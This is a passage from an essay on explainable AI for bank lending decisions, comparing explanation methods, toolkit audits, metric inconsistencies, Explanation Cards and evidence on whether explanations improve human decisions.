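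The filter doesn't account for access to the model either. Like IBM's decision tree, the ranking could therefore lead a bank with a closed vendor model to CEM, which the researchers treat as working with any model.

Lawyers who see actual explanations may judge them differently. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to act as a bank's internal adviser and assess explanations of refused loans under the GDPR. They received nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews. The explanations came from SHAP, DiCE and LORE, which gives one rule for the refusal and another for a different outcome. The researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. Small majorities of the experts thought that DiCE would help a customer contest a decision and that SHAP's explanation of a single refusal gave too little information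 about the reasons.

The study is small and concerns a different law, so it doesn't show that DiCE should outrank SHAP under Article 86. Its more important finding is that the experts' view of whether an explanation complied depended closely on whether it would help the customer exercise her rights. No column in the ratings table measures that. One interviewee called the explanations "a very good intermediate level before the final product". Sovrano and colleagues leave presentation out of their scores because it varies between organisations and cultures, so they are also scoring explanations at that intermediate level.

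*How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024) looks at European law beyond the AI Act and concludes that each legal basis requires explanations with different properties. The best method under Article 86 of the AI Act may therefore not be the best under the GDPR.

### Measuring explanations instead

A bank can measure some of these properties on its own model instead of relying on general ratings. *Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) presents AutoXAI, a selector that does this automatically. The user picks a question from Liao and colleagues' question bank and a type of explanation, and gives each desired property a weight. AutoXAI keeps the suitable methods, tries different settings for each, measures the resulting explanations, and ranks the combinations of method and setting by a weighted average.

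In the main example, a physician wants to know why a neural network made a prediction about a patient with diabetes. The weights are 2 for fidelity, 1 for robustness and 0.5 for using few features. Fidelity here means how well the explanation predicts the change in the model's output when the inputs change. On data from 442 patients, the best LIME explanation scored 1.02 and the best SHAP explanation −0.29. On a second diabetes dataset, the scores were 1.41 and 1.28. (The numbers can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 because AutoXAI rescales each measure against earlier results.)

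LIME beat SHAP on both datasets, although Sovrano and colleagues rate SHAP far higher. Part of the difference may be that AutoXAI used Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and the measures may explain another part. The results show that a bank can't assume a published rating will hold for its own model and data, but they don't establish that LIME is better in general.

AutoXAI has the same weakness as the legal score because it averages. For the 442 patients, a LIME explanation with five features had higher measured fidelity than one with a single feature (1.07 against 0.83), but the single-feature explanation ranked first because it was shorter. Stable explanations are "mandatory" in the example, but stability is only one term in the average. Cugny and colleagues warn that a short explanation can hide a bias in the model and want the physician to look at explanations of different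 lengths before choosing.

Measurement takes time, but probably not enough to deter a bank. Measuring LIME's robustness took about 488 seconds on a laptop, and two shortcuts cut this to 1.2 seconds with a similar result. Manipulation is a more serious concern. Seth and Sankarapu warn that people can adjust an evaluation's settings until they get the outcome they want, so a bank should choose its measures before it sees the results.

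Later selectors build on the same idea. *PnPXAI* (2025) describes software that also tunes explanation methods against quality measures. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) merge the feature rankings of several methods instead of picking one. The merging takes account of complexity, faithfulness and stability.

The framework in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* first drops any option if another is at least as good on fidelity, stability and cost and better on at least one, without averaging the scores. The remaining options form a Pareto front. The researchers tried this with 67 versions of heat maps for a network that classifies skin lesions. Some versions had shrunk the map to a single value, so it looked the same whatever the image showed. These maps were perfectly stable, with a score of 1.00, but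 almost useless, with a fidelity of 0.05. They stayed on the front because no other option could beat their stability.

Minimum scores remove such options. For two of its three user profiles, the framework can select an option for its greater stability only if that option's fidelity is at least 0.70. For the clinical profile, it selects the option with the highest fidelity and uses cost and stability only to break ties. That is much closer to what "mandatory" should mean. However, the researchers rescale fidelity against the other versions they tested, so adding worse versions could push a mediocre one above 0.70. No clinician has reviewed the heat maps yet.

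A legal minimum would need a measure that doesn't depend on how competing methods perform. For a counterfactual, a bank could use a pass-or-fail test, such as whether the model approves the application after the suggested change. Lenders have some time to develop such tests because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, the practical reach of Article 86 depends on the postponed timetable for high-risk systems.

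## How much of the frameworks existing software implements

A bank can require a minimum score for its explanations only if it has software that calculates the score. Toolkits are software packages that produce explanations, measure their quality, or both. Two research teams have checked what these packages offer, one against a list of users' questions and the other against a list of criteria for good explanations. Their results show which parts of an explainability framework a bank can get from existing software and which it has to supply itself.

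### 112 questions and 23 tools

Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, checked 23 tools against a bank of 112 questions that people might ask about an AI system. Ten are open-source packages for explaining models, including Captum and AI Explainability 360, and four are commercial products with the same purpose. The other nine are AutoML tools, which automate much of model building. The researchers consulted several vendors' websites in December 2024, so their audit describes the tools as they were around then.

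The questions cover six components, from the training data to an AI agent that advises the user. The researchers also marked which kinds of user each question would help, such as domain experts, who know a field like lending but little about machine learning.

| Component | Questions | For domain experts | Example | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 21 | 3 | Are some populations under-represented? | Better in commercial tools than in open-source ones |
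| Analysis set-up | 11 | 7 | Why does this performance measure suit the problem? | None in the 14 explanation tools; 7 in the best AutoML tools |
| Learning process | 19 | 0 | Were there any errors during training? | Limited, even in AutoML tools |
| Model output | 17 | 11 | What small changes would lead to a different prediction? | About 9 in Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox and in DataRobot, a commercial AutoML tool |
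| Model quality | 17 | 2 | Does the model perform worse for some groups? | Error analysis and fairness checks in some tools, including Microsoft's |
| Advice from an AI agent | 27 | 1 | Do we need more data on some groups? | None in any tool |

No tool does well on all six components. Paterakis and colleagues therefore sorted the tools into four groups for their summary (open-source and commercial tools of each type) and took the best tool in each group for each component. The summary shows better coverage than a bank would get from any single package, but the researchers still call it low. To get the combined coverage, a bank would have to install several packages and make sure they all described the same version of its model.

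The low total partly reflects how Paterakis and colleagues wrote the questions. They propose a framework in which an AI agent gathers information from every stage of a project and suggests improvements, and 27 of the 112 questions are about such suggestions. Tools that weren't designed to make them score zero on those questions. The researchers acknowledge that most tools serve particular components and that it would be unreasonable to expect an explanation package to describe the training process. Their summary also compares the tools with their own framework, which they have not implemented or tested with users.

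Three of the paper's five authors work for JADBio, which sells one of the AutoML tools, although they declare no competing financial interests. In the paper's assessment, JADBio and Amazon's SageMaker Autopilot cover the most questions about setting up the analysis, with 7 of 11 each. That may well be accurate, since helping users set up an analysis is a large part of what an AutoML tool does. But a bank shouldn't choose a vendor based on these results until an independent team has repeated the assessment.

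### Whose questions they are

Paterakis and colleagues criticise existing tools for serving data scientists and neglecting everyone else, yet they mark only 24 of their own 112 questions as relevant to domain experts. The agent is meant to talk to non-experts, but it has 26 questions for data analysts and data scientists and only one that also serves domain experts. The researchers explain this, at least for questions about data, by saying that domain experts ask broad questions, such as whether the data are reliable. They hope a language model will eventually answer these by combining the answers to many narrow technical questions.

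The three kinds of user are data analysts, data scientists and domain experts. A loan officer would count as a domain expert, but a refused applicant doesn't fit any of the three. Some questions about the model's output would still help her, such as which small changes would lead to a different prediction, and several tools can find such changes. None of the 112 questions covers whom she can contact for a human review or what the law entitles her to, though both matter in the ICO's guidance and in European law.

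Four questions about the analysis set-up have no answer in any of the 23 tools:

- What output can I expect from the model?
- How does the validation procedure work, shown visually?
- Does the performance measure fit the organisation's goals?
- What counts as success?

All four are for domain experts, alone or with others. The last two also come closest to what explainability frameworks call context. Suppose a bank trains its credit model for overall accuracy, but most wants to avoid refusing customers who would have repaid. The model may meet the developers' specification exactly and still be wrong for the bank. Software can't detect this unless someone specifies what the bank wants.

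### Twelve criteria for an explanation

A bank also has to measure the quality of an answer, since an available answer can still be bad. In their 2023 survey *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, Le, Nauta and colleagues examined which aspects of quality could be measured with toolkits. They used twelve criteria, known as Co-12 because each name starts with "co". In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues had collected these criteria from earlier writing on what makes an explanation good.

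The table shows how many metrics toolkits offered for each criterion in one common case, feature attribution for tabular data, such as SHAP values for a loan application.

| Criterion | What a good explanation does | Metrics in toolkits, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Reflects what the model computes | 14 |
| Completeness | Covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible | 1 |
| Consistency | Stays the same for identical inputs | 0 |
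| Continuity | Changes little for similar inputs | 7 |
| Contrastivity | Shows why this outcome occurred and not another | 0 |
| Covariate complexity | Uses concepts and relationships people can understand | 0, and none for any other case |
| Compactness | Is short | 3 |
| Composition | Has a clear format and structure | 0, and none for any other case |
| Confidence | Includes accurate information about certainty | 0, and none for any other case |
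| Context | Suits the recipient's needs and expertise | 0, and none for any other case |
| Coherence | Agrees with what people already know | 7 |
| Controllability | Lets the recipient correct it or interact with it | 0, and none for any other case |

Correctness is another name for faithfulness, and compactness is another name for sparsity. Consistency and continuity are separate names for the two problems that Sovrano and colleagues rated together as stability.

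Nauta and colleagues insist on measuring correctness and coherence separately. Suppose the bank's model has learned to treat a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk. A correct explanation would include the birthplace, and a loan officer might reject it as absurd. An explanation that listed only debt would score higher on coherence because it better fits what the officer knows about lending, but it would hide the model's fault.

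Correctness metrics usually work by changing the input. To test an explanation of a refused loan, the software replaces the applicant's debt with a neutral value, runs the model again and records how much the score moves. It repeats this for income, savings and the other features, then checks whether the features that moved the score most are the ones ranked most important in the explanation. These tests share a weakness with SHAP, since replacing one feature at a time can produce combinations of values that no real applicant could have.

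### What toolkits could measure

Le and colleagues searched GitHub in December 2022, added results from a general web search and a large machine-learning conference, and kept packages with at least one metric for evaluating explanations. The resulting 17 toolkits contained 86 metrics in total. Twelve of the toolkits only evaluate explanations, and five mainly produce them.

Quantus covered the most criteria, six of the twelve. Eight toolkits covered only one, which was correctness in five cases. Across all 17 toolkits, seven criteria had at least one metric. The other five had none: understandable concepts, clear structure, information about certainty, relevance to the person's needs, and control over the explanation. A designer would need these five to check whether an explanation suits its recipient.

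The number of available metrics depends heavily on the type of explanation. Of the 86 metrics, 52 work on heat maps and 51 on other feature attributions, and many work on both. Only two work on decision trees and rules. A bank that followed Rudin's advice and used a readable rule list would find little software to measure how good its rules were as explanations. This matters less for correctness, because rules that make the decision can't misdescribe it, but the bank might still want to know whether its customers could understand them.

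Counterfactual explanations have less support for testing. The survey has no separate category for them, and the few contrastivity metrics in toolkits worked only on images. A bank that sent applicants counterfactuals in 2023 would therefore have had to write its own tests, including the simple check that the suggested change leads to approval.

Le and colleagues also scored each toolkit from 0 to 5 for active maintenance, based on recent changes and numbered releases. Half of the 12 evaluation toolkits scored 2 or less. A company might use a credit model for ten years, and a package that nobody updates could stop working long before then. The toolkits that mainly produce explanations were generally more mature than the evaluation toolkits. Le and colleagues recommended Quantus for most people developing explanation methods, partly because it was well documented and worked with the two most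 common neural network frameworks.

### What five toolkits contain

The two audits and a later toolkit comparison, *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), show fairly clearly what five well-known packages implement.

| Toolkit | What it is for | Measures of explanation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quantus | Evaluating explanations; users bring their own data | More than 30 metrics, covering six criteria |
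| OpenXAI | Comparing feature attribution methods on supplied datasets, with a public leaderboard | Metrics for correctness, continuity and agreement between methods |
| Captum | Producing feature attributions for neural networks, including language models | Infidelity and sensitivity |
| AI Explainability 360 | Producing several kinds of explanation, including similar cases and contrasts | Faithfulness and monotonicity |
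| Responsible AI Toolbox | Explaining models, analysing their errors and checking fairness | Not among the 17 toolkits with such metrics |

In practice, a bank that wanted to follow most of the frameworks would need at least two of these packages. It could use AI Explainability 360 to find past customers who resemble an applicant, but that package's two metrics measure only the correctness of feature attributions, so they would not show whether these examples helped the loan officer. Microsoft's toolbox could show that the model is wrong more often about self-employed applicants, which the officer needs to know before relying on the score.

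The toolkits also cover some parts of the research frameworks better than others. Of the six properties that Krutský and colleagues derived from the AI Act, toolkits can measure faithfulness and robustness fairly directly, and a developer can measure scalability by timing the method. Coherence metrics give some indication of verifiability. Actionability and intuitiveness, which the framework puts first for a refused applicant, had no direct metric in the 2023 survey. Muhammad and Yow's explainability score has a similar gap, because 15% of it depends on usefulness to recipients, which the assessor would have to work out without help from the software.

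### Whether toolkits agree on the same metric

If several toolkits offer a metric with the same name, a regulator might assume that they all measure the same thing. Le and colleagues tested this with infidelity, the metric that the largest number of toolkits included. Infidelity measures how badly an explanation predicts the effect of changing the input:

INFD = E[(Iᵀ Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here x is the input, f is the model, Φ is the list of importance scores in the explanation, and I is a random change to the input. The term IᵀΦ is the change in output that the explanation implies, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. If the explanation implies that an applicant's score will move by 0.05, but it moves by 0.08, the squared error is 0.03², or 0.0009. Infidelity is the average of this squared error over many random changes, so lower is better.

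The researchers took explanations from three feature attribution methods for a network's classification of one image of a handwritten digit. They calculated the infidelity of each explanation with the metric's original code and with three toolkits, always using the default settings.

| Software | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
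| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |

Quantus gave a value about 20,000 times as high as the original code did for the same explanation of the same image. Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the toolkits' default ways of changing the input. The formula doesn't specify how large the random changes should be, and larger changes can greatly raise the result because the formula squares the errors.

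All four programs ranked the three methods in the same order, which is reassuring, though the comparison used only one image. The size of the differences varied, however. Captum scored Saliency about 5% worse than GradientShap, while Quantus scored it more than 200 times worse. A developer using Captum might reasonably choose Saliency because it is simpler, but one using Quantus would rule it out.

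Differences between toolkits matter for any framework that sets a passing score. Suppose a regulator required an infidelity below 10. Integrated Gradients and GradientShap would pass with the original code and with InterpretDL, but all three methods would fail with Captum and Quantus. Without breaking any rule, a bank could choose a toolkit that let its explanations pass. To prevent this, the requirement would have to specify the toolkit, its version and its settings, or at least how the input is changed. Le and colleagues advise researchers to report these details and to compare scores only within one toolkit.

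Even if toolkits agreed with each other, different metrics could still disagree. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) applied eight metrics to explanations of why a model is uncertain about a prediction. Most metrics ranked the explanation methods similarly from case to case, but the metrics agreed little with one another. Some disagreement is natural because a short explanation is not necessarily correct. A bank therefore needs to decide which criterion matters before it measures anything.

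### When software departs from the method it names

A toolkit can also produce explanations that differ from those of the method it is meant to implement. Lee and colleagues looked for such errors by building small neural networks by hand. Because they set the internal values themselves, they knew how each input affected the output and could check the explanations against that. They liken this to unit testing, in which programmers check one small piece of a program at a time.

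One of the researchers' networks receives some inputs that have no effect on its classification, so a good feature attribution should give them no importance. Captum's version of the DeepLIFT method had an average error of 62.9, while the other six methods tested had an error of zero.

The cause was a single step in the calculation. For networks that output probabilities, DeepLIFT's inventors recommended explaining the raw scores computed just before the probabilities, then normalising the result. Captum normalised when it explained the probabilities but not when it explained the raw scores. The error fell to 0.991 when the researchers switched to the raw scores, and to zero when they also added the normalisation.

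Captum's default version of DeepLIFT had an error of only 0.002 on a network trained in the ordinary way for the same task, so a developer who tested it on a typical trained model might never have noticed the fault. Captum is one of the most popular packages of its kind, and someone found the fault by testing it where the right answer was known.

Two methods that estimate the same quantity can also perform very differently. Captum includes KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling, both of which approximate Shapley values. In one test, some inputs cancelled the effect of others, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less informative. The average error was 0.470 for KernelSHAP and 0.055 for Shapley value sampling. In another test, the weight of one input depended on another, as when salary matters more for young borrowers than for old ones. The errors were 0.128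 for KernelSHAP and 0.073 for Shapley value sampling.

These errors depend somewhat on how the researchers defined the right answer, which was mostly the effect of setting an input to zero. Another definition could favour another method. Hand-built networks are also much simpler than a bank's credit model. Still, the results show that "we used SHAP" is too vague for technical documentation. An authority that wants to reproduce a bank's explanation needs the name of the algorithm, the package and its version, and the background data.

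### Whether the gaps have closed

Le and colleagues examined Quantus 0.3.1, Captum 0.5.0 and AI Explainability 0.2.1, all of which date from 2022 or earlier. Toolkits change quickly, and the five missing criteria would not be hard to add, because researchers had already published at least one metric for each. Nauta and colleagues found these metrics when they reviewed 361 papers from 2014 to 2020.

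| Missing criterion | A published metric | What a bank would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate complexity | How consistently a feature stands for a concept that people recognise | A list of concepts |
| Composition | How realistic a generated explanation looks next to real cases | Real cases |
| Confidence | How accurate the stated certainty is | Cases with known outcomes |
| Context | How difficult it would be to act on a counterfactual | An estimate of the effort each change takes |
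| Controllability | How much human feedback improves the explanation | People to give feedback |

Most of these metrics appeared in only two or three papers each, and some are narrow. For example, looking realistic is only a small part of what makes an explanation well composed. The metric for context, however, is just what a refused applicant needs, because a program that could estimate how hard each change is for a typical customer could put the easiest one first.

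More recent research has mostly focused on the technical criteria. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications and sorts their metrics into 41 groups, which it classifies by seven desirable qualities: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Plausibility concerns what people find believable, but the list omits relevance to the recipient's needs and control over the explanation, partly because the review covers only metrics that a computer can calculate without a user study.

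In March 2026, Schiller and colleagues adapted four of the twelve criteria for their framework: correctness, consistency, continuity and compactness. They left out the other eight because these depended on the application, required users or raised conceptual problems. They still cited the 2023 survey when stating that Quantus covers six criteria.

A review of published metrics doesn't show what current software can measure, and a current release of Quantus or Captum may well measure more than its 2022 version did. The recent papers suggest, however, that the field has made less progress on the criteria that concern recipients than on those that concern models. Before relying on a toolkit, a bank should check the release it plans to install against the twelve criteria for its own type of explanation, which would take an afternoon and be more informative than any published total.

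### Criteria left to user studies

Le and colleagues suggest that context, confidence and controllability may be hard to measure automatically and better suited to user studies. Researchers don't run such studies regularly enough for this to be satisfactory. Of the 312 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review that introduced an explanation method, 22% included a user study. Only 23% of those studies involved experts in the relevant field, or about 5% of all the papers. One paper in three offered only a few convincing-looking examples as evidence.

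Quantitative evaluation became somewhat more common between 2016 and 2020, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%. The papers came from twelve large computer science conferences, so the figures are weak evidence about journals on design or human-computer interaction, where studies with people are more common. The figures are also several years old, but they cover the period when many of the methods now in toolkits first appeared, including SHAP, Anchors and CEM.

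Developers have good reasons to test explanations without users at an early stage. They can generate thousands of versions of an explanation by adjusting its settings, far more than people could compare. Users also tend to prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, so they may rate a method poorly even when it accurately reports a model's strange behaviour. And if an explanation looks wrong, users can't tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

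These are good arguments for measuring correctness by computer, but they don't apply to relevance, because only a loan officer can say what he needs to know. The AI researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, whose classification of evaluations most of this literature follows, recommended automatic measures mainly for kinds of explanation that user studies had already shown to be understandable. Many researchers have used the measures without such studies.

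### Context and risk level as inputs

Neither audit directly tested whether a tool could take context and risk level as inputs, and neither describes a tool that does. None of the 112 questions covers how much harm the system could cause, its legal category or which explanation the law requires. The twelve criteria include context, meaning the recipient's needs, but not risk.

The decision tree behind AI Explainability 360 has no question about the stakes either. AutoXAI and the framework for small devices go a little further. AutoXAI lets users weight the desired properties, and the framework lets them set a tolerance for risk. But neither determines the risk level from a description of the system, so the user has to know it already.

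A company that goes through every step from context of use to explanation method will do most of the work in documents rather than in software. It might classify its credit model as high-risk in a legal memo, list who will receive explanations in a design document, and choose SHAP in a programmer's notebook. If the lawyers later change the memo, the notebook will stay the same unless someone tells the programmer.

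### The case for leaving context out of the library

A toolkit's developer could argue that software should leave the risk level to the company that uses it. The code for SHAP does the same arithmetic for a mortgage, a holiday loan and a film recommendation, and only the company running it knows which one is involved. A risk level built into the software would also go out of date when the rules changed. The EU narrowed its definition of a safety component in July 2026, so any package that contained the old definition would have needed an update.

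Legal classification is hard even for specialists, as the many unclear cases in appliedAI's study showed. The volunteers who maintain an open-source library are in a much worse position to do it, and a bank that relied on their classification would still be responsible for the result. A small library that does one thing is also easier to test than a large one that tries to manage compliance. The fault in Captum's DeepLIFT was hard to find even without compliance features in the library.

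This reply seems right about the risk level. The bank should determine it, record the reasons and defend them. The bank should also be the one to find out what loan officers and applicants want to know.

The reply is weaker for default settings, because they already contain decisions about context. A counterfactual method that may change any feature can suggest changes the recipient can't make, as CEM first did in Liao and colleagues' hospital trial. SHAP's background data determine whom an applicant is compared with. An infidelity metric's default perturbations can determine whether an explanation passes. A user who accepts all these defaults has made several choices about context without noticing, and people who pick a method because it is easy to install are probably the most likely to accept them.

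A toolkit could deal with this without any legal rules built in. It could require the user to list the features that can't change before it produces a counterfactual, and it could save the background data, settings and version number with every explanation. It could also include the published metric for the difficulty of acting on a counterfactual and let the bank fill in the estimates. These are ordinary features for a software library, and they would make it much easier for an auditor to repeat the bank's work.

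The bank could keep a short file with each model. For the credit model, the file would name the applicant and the loan officer as recipients, give the risk level and the reason for it, list the features that applicants can't change, and set a minimum for each measure, along with the toolkit and settings to use. Whenever the bank retrained the model, its software could run the checks and block the release if, for example, more than a few of the suggested changes no longer led to approval. If the lawyers raised the risk level, they would update the same file, and the stricter minimums would apply to the next release.

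## Whether people can use the explanations they receive

A counterfactual can pass all a bank's release checks and still be of little use to the refused applicant. The checks confirm that the suggested change leads to approval in the exact case the bank tested, but the applicant may want to plan two years of saving around it. The loan officer, looking at a SHAP chart, may want to judge how the model treats other customers like her. Both must draw conclusions about cases the explanation doesn't cover, and for complex models those conclusions may have no basis. Experiments have also found that explanations improve people's decisions only slightly.

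### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) propose a minimum test, which is that a person who receives an explanation should know something about the model's behaviour that the prediction alone didn't reveal. They call explanations that pass this test *informative*.

The test depends on what the person already knows. Suppose the applicant knows only that the bank's model belongs to a set F, say all decision trees. Once she learns her score, she can rule out every tree that would have given her a different one, which leaves the set F_predict. The explanation then lets her rule out every tree that doesn't fit it, which leaves the set F_explain.

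Now take a random sample S of other applicants and consider every combination of scores that the trees in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

Pr[ F_explain excludes a combination on S that F_predict allows ] > 0

This is a low standard, because an explanation meets it even if it only shows how the model treats a tiny group of nearly identical applicants. Common methods still fail to meet it when the model could be arbitrarily complex.

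| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchors rule with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchors rule without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual found by a search | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Closest possible counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions |

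SHAP fails because an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and its scores for cases that share at least one exact feature value with her. A deep enough tree can give those cases scores that produce her SHAP values and still treat any finite group of people who share none of her feature values in any way. A counterfactual found by a search shows the outcome for one altered case. The closest possible counterfactual shows more, because everyone who differs less from the applicant must also be refused. Practical software searches for a close case but does not guarantee that it is the closest.

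Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because any finite number of them can leave the same gap. Better presentation doesn't solve it either, because the explanation itself lacks the information.

The theorems are less damning for a real bank than they may sound. They cover only what someone can conclude with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to future work. The proofs also assume that two people almost never have exactly the same value for a feature, but loan applicants often share an age in years or a type of housing. Real trees also have limited depth, though this helps an applicant only if she knows the limit, and a very deep tree can still behave erratically. The proof for SHAP uses samples of about 2ᴷ cases for trees of depth K, or 8 cases at depth 3 and over a million at depth 20.

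Günther and colleagues think the methods have some use. A developer looking for a bug can treat a SHAP chart as a hint and test it, but the applicant can't run the model, so she needs some assurance about how it behaves in cases close to hers.

### Three assumptions about a counterfactual

Several of the same researchers suggest how a bank could provide that assurance in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. They start from what people are likely to read into a counterfactual. Their example is the 32-year-old whose bank advised her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. If she plans to save the money over two years, she makes at least the first two of these assumptions, and perhaps the third:

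- *Monotonicity*: going further than the advice does no harm. If $14,000 is enough, then $16,000 is too, and a higher income won't count against her.
- *Stability of the counterfactual*: the advice survives modest changes in her other features. It will still work when she is 34.
- *Stability around the input*: the same change works for similar people. Someone of about her age and income, with less than $5,000 in the account, would also get the loan after saving another $10,000 or so.

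A complex model can violate all three assumptions. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, may divide applicants into small, irregular regions of approval and refusal. The altered case with $14,000 might sit in a narrow strip of approvals. Saving $16,000 could then move her into a region of refusals, and so could getting a year older. An applicant who earns slightly more might miss the strip entirely. The researchers plotted a forest of 20 trees trained on American income data and found a counterfactual for which none of the three assumptions held.

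Both kinds of stability have a precise definition. Let x₀ be the applicant's data, x_C the counterfactual, f the model's score and t the score needed for approval. The counterfactual is stable if there is a box of cases around x_C, with a lower and upper limit for each feature, in which f(x) ≥ t throughout. It is stable around the input if there is a box around x₀ in which

f(x) < t ≤ f(x + x_C − x₀)

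Everyone in the second box is currently refused and would be approved after making the same change. For continuous models, the researchers prove that a counterfactual is informative if and only if it has at least one of the two kinds of stability. Monotonicity alone isn't enough, because it covers only people who match the counterfactual exactly in every feature but one, and a randomly chosen applicant almost never does.

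### What the card adds

An Explanation Card is a short text that accompanies the explanation and sets out which conclusions are safe. The researchers' main example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data from the time of the Deutschmark. The bank has refused an applicant with no savings and advises her to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. The card then adds three things:

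- The advice holds for any savings above 100 marks, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- Changes in other features may alter the result.
- Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

The first and third items describe the boxes around the counterfactual and the applicant, and the second is a warning about what lies outside the counterfactual's box. Without the card, the applicant might well have opened both accounts on the same day. The condition also gives the bank a reason to ask why its model would penalise a customer for having a checking account.

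A decision tree makes the boxes easy to compute. The software follows the path to the approving leaf and collects the conditions along the way. For the second box, it also shifts the approving region back by the suggested change and keeps the part that overlaps with the applicant's own leaf. The paper's loan cards all use single trees, so a bank with a large forest or a neural network would need another way to find the boxes. The researchers note that their regions resemble Anchors rules. That may help, but a rule with exceptions would give the applicant only a probability, and the card is supposed to give a guarantee.

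The sample card also doesn't cover what happens to the advice if the bank retrains the model. A bank could add an expiry date or promise to honour the advice for a year.

### A card for a doctor

SHAP needs a more technical card. In the paper's example, a doctor uses a model to predict heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, which means his age lowers the predicted risk. The doctor might assume that patients of a similar age have similar values. She can check this on a chart of many patients. In one of the paper's models, most patients around 43 do have values between −0.3 and −0.1.

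The chart can still mislead her. If the values for age rise towards zero at 53, she may conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if he were ten years older. In another of the paper's examples, the SHAP values for age rose among similar patients while the model's prediction for the patient fell with age. Changing the patient's age can also change the SHAP values of his other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the chart for age doesn't show those changes. The chart matches how the prediction changes with age exactly only if the model is additive, meaning that it adds up a separate contribution from each feature.

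Few models are additive everywhere, but many may be close to it among similar patients. The card therefore uses the 50 patients most like the current one. For each feature, it plots their SHAP values and a band showing the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the software varies that feature. The doctor can use the chart as a rough guide to the model's behaviour if the band is narrow, but should ignore it if the band is wide.

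The researchers acknowledge this card is harder to read than the loan card and hope someone will design a simpler one. A busy doctor may not have time to compare a dozen bands, so the hospital's software could compare them for her and hide any chart whose band is too wide.

### Cards and the AI Act

The paper also argues that cards could help companies comply with the AI Act. A card could form part of the provider's instructions under Article 13, since it helps the deployer interpret an output and describes the explanation's limits. The deployer could then draw on the card when preparing the explanation it owes an affected person under Article 86.

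This would help a bank whose vendor currently supplies only a score. The vendor has access to the model, so it can compute the boxes, which the bank usually can't. Instructions normally come once, with the product, but each card describes a single output, so the vendor would have to build card-writing into its software. The researchers think this is feasible with text templates. Their legal argument is cautious, and much will depend on the harmonised standards still in development.

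The researchers have not tested the cards with users. They leave it to future work to find out whether the cards prevent misunderstandings and what conclusions people draw from explanations. They cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues as evidence that lay people find counterfactuals easier to understand when they describe a region rather than a single point. This is encouraging, but a card is longer than a plain counterfactual, and an applicant who has just read that she won't get the loan may not study the conditions in the third paragraph.

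### The average effect on decisions

Researchers have tested ordinary explanations on people many times. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people chose between categories, and Haag measured how often they chose correctly. The results are standardised mean differences, where a value of 1 means the group averages differ by one standard deviation.

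| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
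| – counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The first comparison involved about 4,600 participants and the second about 7,700. Most of the benefit came from the AI's prediction, and explanations added very little. If people's accuracy with AI alone has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 equals about one percentage point. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

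An effect this small is also hard to detect. An experiment with two separate groups would need roughly 1,900 people in each to have an 80% chance of finding a difference of 0.09. Individual studies are usually far smaller, so it isn't surprising that their results conflict.

The type of explanation made no significant difference in Haag's meta-analysis, which is a problem for frameworks that focus on choosing one. Averaging may partly explain the result, since Haag combined many tasks and a type that suits one task may hinder another. The meta-analysis also didn't compare explanations chosen with a framework against those chosen without one, so it can't show whether using a framework helps. It does show that adding an explanation to an AI system doesn't guarantee better decisions.

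Helping people make accurate judgments is only one purpose of an explanation. A counterfactual explanation that does not help someone classify cases may still help an applicant who wants to know what to change.

### Deciding on loans

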